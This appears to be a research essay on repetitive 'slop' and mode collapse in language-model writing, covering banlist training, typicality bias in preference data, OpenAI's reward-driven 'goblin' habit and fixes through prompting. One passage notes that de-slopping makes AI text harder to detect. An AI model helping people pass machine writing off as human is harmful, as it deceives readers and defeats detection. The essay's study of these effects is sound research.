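Language models gave all the writing scores. The scoring guide GPT-5 used mainly covers faults such as bad grammar, formatting errors, incoherence and repetition, with one item for overall quality. A steady score therefore shows that the training did not damage the writing, but it is much weaker evidence of whether anyone would enjoy the text more. Paech and colleagues ask for a repeat with human raters. They also tested only creative writing, so the effect on emails or reports is unknown.

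A more basic problem is that the suppression figures count only the patterns on the banlist. If a model replaces every "flickered" with an unlisted word such as "glimmered", measured suppression of "flickered" is 100%, even though the prose is just as repetitive. When Paech and colleagues grouped writers by their most overused phrases, the FTPO version of gemma-3-12b landed closer to human authors than any other model did, which is some evidence against such a simple swap.

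To find new habits, their software can also ban the first list, have the model write again, and add whatever is now over-represented. According to the notes in the settings file, two rounds are enough to catch most slop. But the 2,000-pattern list contains no such additions, because in its published settings the first-round quotas total 2,000 and the later quotas are all zero.

An independent test suggests that replacements matter. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* includes an FTPO version of Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of the model in the main experiments. The chance that two characters picked at random from its stories shared a name fell from 9.1% to 4.4%. "Tiber" was the most common name both before the training, with 68 characters in about 200 stories, and after it, with 47. When the prompt also banned 20 names, "Fitzwilliam" became the most common, with 51. The training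 halved the repetition of stock opening lines in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged.

Halving repetition is a real gain, though well short of 90%. The two figures measure different things, since the name test counts every repeated name, including names not on a banlist. The name test is closer to what someone who reads many of a model's stories would notice.

The same study tried a method that tracks how often the model uses each name. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names. A program rejects sets with names that the model has used too often, either in its normal output or in the current run. Across 20 models, this cut the chance of a shared name by an average of 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Most of the gain came from asking for several sets, which cut the chance by 89% even without tracking. The method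 suits names because a program can swap them without rewriting the sentence, but nobody has yet shown that it works for phrases.

People also use the word "tapestry" and the construction "not X, but Y", so a model that never uses them is also unlike a human writer. Boggia argues that the target should be the human rate for each genre. In the Italian experiments, a small add-on to the model removed the construction almost completely, and reducing the add-on's strength brought the rate back to the human level. The Antislop Sampler's ban strength can be adjusted in a similar way, but Paech and colleagues did not tune it to match human frequencies.

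Removing slop also makes AI text harder to recognise. The possible harms that Paech and colleagues list for their work include attempts to evade AI-text detection and the accidental suppression of dialects and minority styles. They recommend that people review the banlists before use, and they provide a way to exempt words. These precautions could protect a dialect, but they would not stop someone from passing off a model's writing as their own.

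## Whether training on human preferences causes the overuse

The usual explanation for why language models overuse certain phrases is that they are trained on human preferences, through RLHF or DPO. According to this explanation, raters slightly prefer familiar wording, training turns this into a strong preference, and the model ends up with a narrow range of answers. There is decent evidence for the last two steps, but much weaker evidence that raters prefer the particular words that models overuse.

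### Slop without mode collapse, and the reverse

The narrowing in the last step is mode collapse. It often accompanies slop, but either can occur alone. A model could avoid every phrase on a banlist and still tell the same story each time, or it could tell very different stories in the same stock phrases.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, print stories that illustrate the difference. They asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye," and all three of their examples continue with a vanished woman named Elara, a cold side of the bed and a man named Liam. A prompt that requests several stories at once, with a probability for each, produced an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. These plots have almost nothing in common, but two of them still use a form of "not X, but Y". The star's end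 "wasn't a violent explosion, no supernova spectacle, just a gentle fade", and the DJ's music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence".

Removing most of the listed patterns with FTPO left the variety of the model's vocabulary almost unchanged. This measure counts different words, so it cannot show whether the plots became more varied.

### What raters prefer

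Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the equivalent tendency in preference data "typicality bias". They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and ε is noise. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, meaning one with pretraining only, gives to the answer. It serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text beyond what its quality deserves.

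Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each give or take 0.07. Some of this preference could be deserved, because equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clearer answer may also be a more probable one.

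A taste for typical text also doesn't obviously explain "delve", which few people use. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found 21 words that had spiked in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They then asked people to choose between abstracts with and without these words. The results were inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

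A follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with the Instruct version, which Meta had tuned further, including with DPO. Both versions continued 9,853 half-finished abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base model, and 813 of those more than the human authors had. The tuning clearly changed the vocabulary, but it also included sample instructions and safety training, so the comparison cannot show whether DPO caused the change.

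The second half of the study tested whether people like the words. Juzek and Ward had the Instruct version write many variants of the same abstracts and discarded any with notorious words such as "delve". They then chose 30 pairs of variants of similar length, one with many of the words that tuning had promoted and the other with few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After excluding nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the variant with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

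That preference is small and may not be real. The main statistical test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, although each person contributed up to 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, gives the same 52.4%. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error. (The paper reports a very small p-value for this analysis because it compares the preference with zero instead of with 50%.) Participants also chose the wordier variant only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". They may have learned to distrust that word too.

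### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Even a slight preference could matter if training amplifies it. Zhang and colleagues put their reward formula into the known mathematical solution for RLHF, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and get

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π* is the ideal result of training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so among those answers, training only raises the starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Any typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, which raises the probability of the most likely answer and lowers the combined probability of the rest.

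In the earlier example of the invented princess, if the three possible names are equally good and α equals β, then γ is 2. "Elara" rises from 84% to 98%, while "Nadia" falls from 11% to 2% and "Freya" from 4% to 0.2%. Halving the temperature would do the same. A weaker penalty makes γ larger and the effect stronger.

This also suggests how a preference for typical text could produce a name that people hardly ever use. "Elara" only has to be the base model's first choice in that particular context for sharpening to make it more frequent. The formula doesn't explain why it was the first choice. It also can't be used with the measured α of 0.57 to predict how much a real model's output will narrow, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

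Reward models may add to the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally. Jiang and colleagues argue that such scores lead training to favour one good answer over others that people like just as much. Part of the weaker match is statistical, though, because correlations usually shrink when the answers differ less in quality.

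The clearest case of a reward creating a verbal habit appears in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". One training reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, this reward tended to be higher for those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

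The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many goblins in the examples it had used for the supervised tuning of GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model picks up a habit from a reward, writes text containing it, and learns it again from that text. In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

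This is strong evidence for amplification, and it comes from a company that could inspect its own rewards. It is weak evidence about what human raters prefer, because OpenAI designed this reward to encourage a playful style and did not intend the goblins.

### Which stage narrows the output

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduces the diversity of a model's output, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this finding. Supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, can also reduce diversity without any preference training. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies that found a similar loss in models trained this way.

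Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of diversity at each stage for Tulu 3, a family of open models whose makers released a version from every stage of training. The models continued poems, and a separate program turned each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between embeddings of continuations from the same prompt. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, so the larger absolute drop came before preference training.

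The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse owes a lot to a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was strangely sure of answers that ought to vary. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, for instance, it strongly favoured 97. janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but then learned that OpenAI had used another method and apologised in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* for spreading the mistake. Replies to that post identify the method as supervised tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. Human preferences had therefore still shaped the model, because raters selected some of its training examples.

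A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97, and on some prompts the base model's answers were the least varied. One reply objected that the post measured only uncertainty about the next token. A model can have many options at every word and still end every story with a wedding party, as one RLHF-trained model reportedly did. The Tulu result supports this objection, because a measure that compares whole poems found a further loss of variety after preference training.

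Tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models produce more varied output than the data they should match, and supervised tuning can correct too much or too little variety. The result depends on the model and the dataset.

### Why different models give similar answers

Slop fingerprints differ between model families, but they also overlap heavily. The overlap suggests that each company's raters and rewards are not the whole cause, since those might be expected to give different companies' models different habits. Jiang and colleagues found a similar overlap in the content of answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported 25 of the models in detail. For 79% of the combinations of model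 and request, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because Jiang and colleagues' reference point is the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. If one answer compares time to a river and another to a thief, they still share a topic, a form and usually a length. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with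 61.2% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So answers to the same request are more alike than they would be if their ideas always differed, but pairs above 0.8 are only two to three times as common, a much smaller gap than the original comparison suggested.

Some of the convergence may also reflect human habits. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. The figure was 90.2% for 43 of the models in the original study. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small online pilot, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

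Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open. One possible cause is that models learn from one another's output, as hobbyists already suspected in 2023. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that even models without RLHF pick up ChatGPT's narrowness this way. OpenAI's goblins are an example of the same process within one company. Learning from other models' output would explain how a habit can continue after the reward that created it is removed, and why a model's slop may not come from its own preference training.

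Ordinary pretraining text is a less likely cause, at least for the overused words in scientific abstracts. In their first study, Juzek and Ward searched news, Wikipedia and older abstracts for their 21 words and found them far less common in all three than in ChatGPT's output. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. They searched a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found that the words weren't especially common in any of them, although most of the samples were small, at about a million words each. Neither search is conclusive, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models were trained on.

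The format of a conversation also affects how varied the output is. Chatbots usually receive a request inside a template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Yun and colleagues gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template, on nine tasks that included finishing stories and inventing news. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, removing it doubled diversity on one set of stories, from 0.19 to 0.38. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" were enough to reduce variety.

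One of the five, a Tulu model, had gone through supervised tuning but no preference training, and its output was also more varied without the template on eight of the nine tasks. The template therefore has an effect that does not depend on preference training, though it is probably not a wholly separate cause. Yun and colleagues think that models learn during tuning to associate the template's markers with a certain way of answering, so the template may trigger patterns learned then.

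### Lost range, and people who imitate it

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that preference training narrows models' creative range and that developers fail to notice because they judge answers one at a time. Ordinary raters prefer a polished poem, and the sameness becomes apparent only across many poems. Gwern also fears that the damage will spread to people, and describes meeting some whose prose looked like ChatGPT's but who insisted they had written it themselves, having learned to write from the chatbot. If later models train on such text, the narrowing could reinforce itself. Gwern calls this a possible existential risk, in the sense of a permanent loss of something people value.

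The evidence here that people imitate models when they write without one is anecdotal. There is better evidence that writing with a model makes people's work more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.

Changing the prompt can bring back much of a model's range, which is the best evidence against a permanent loss. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each, as in the stories that began "Without a goodbye". With the fully tuned Tulu model, it kept diversity at around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's level. The probabilities may not add much. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 with a prompt asking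 for five jokes, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found the method no better than asking for all the answers at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured diversity just by rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the added variety may have been in the wording. Gwern also considers the problem fixable, and points to the music company Suno, which improved its bland lyrics by tuning a better model for them. Gwern thinks the main obstacle is that too few developers care.
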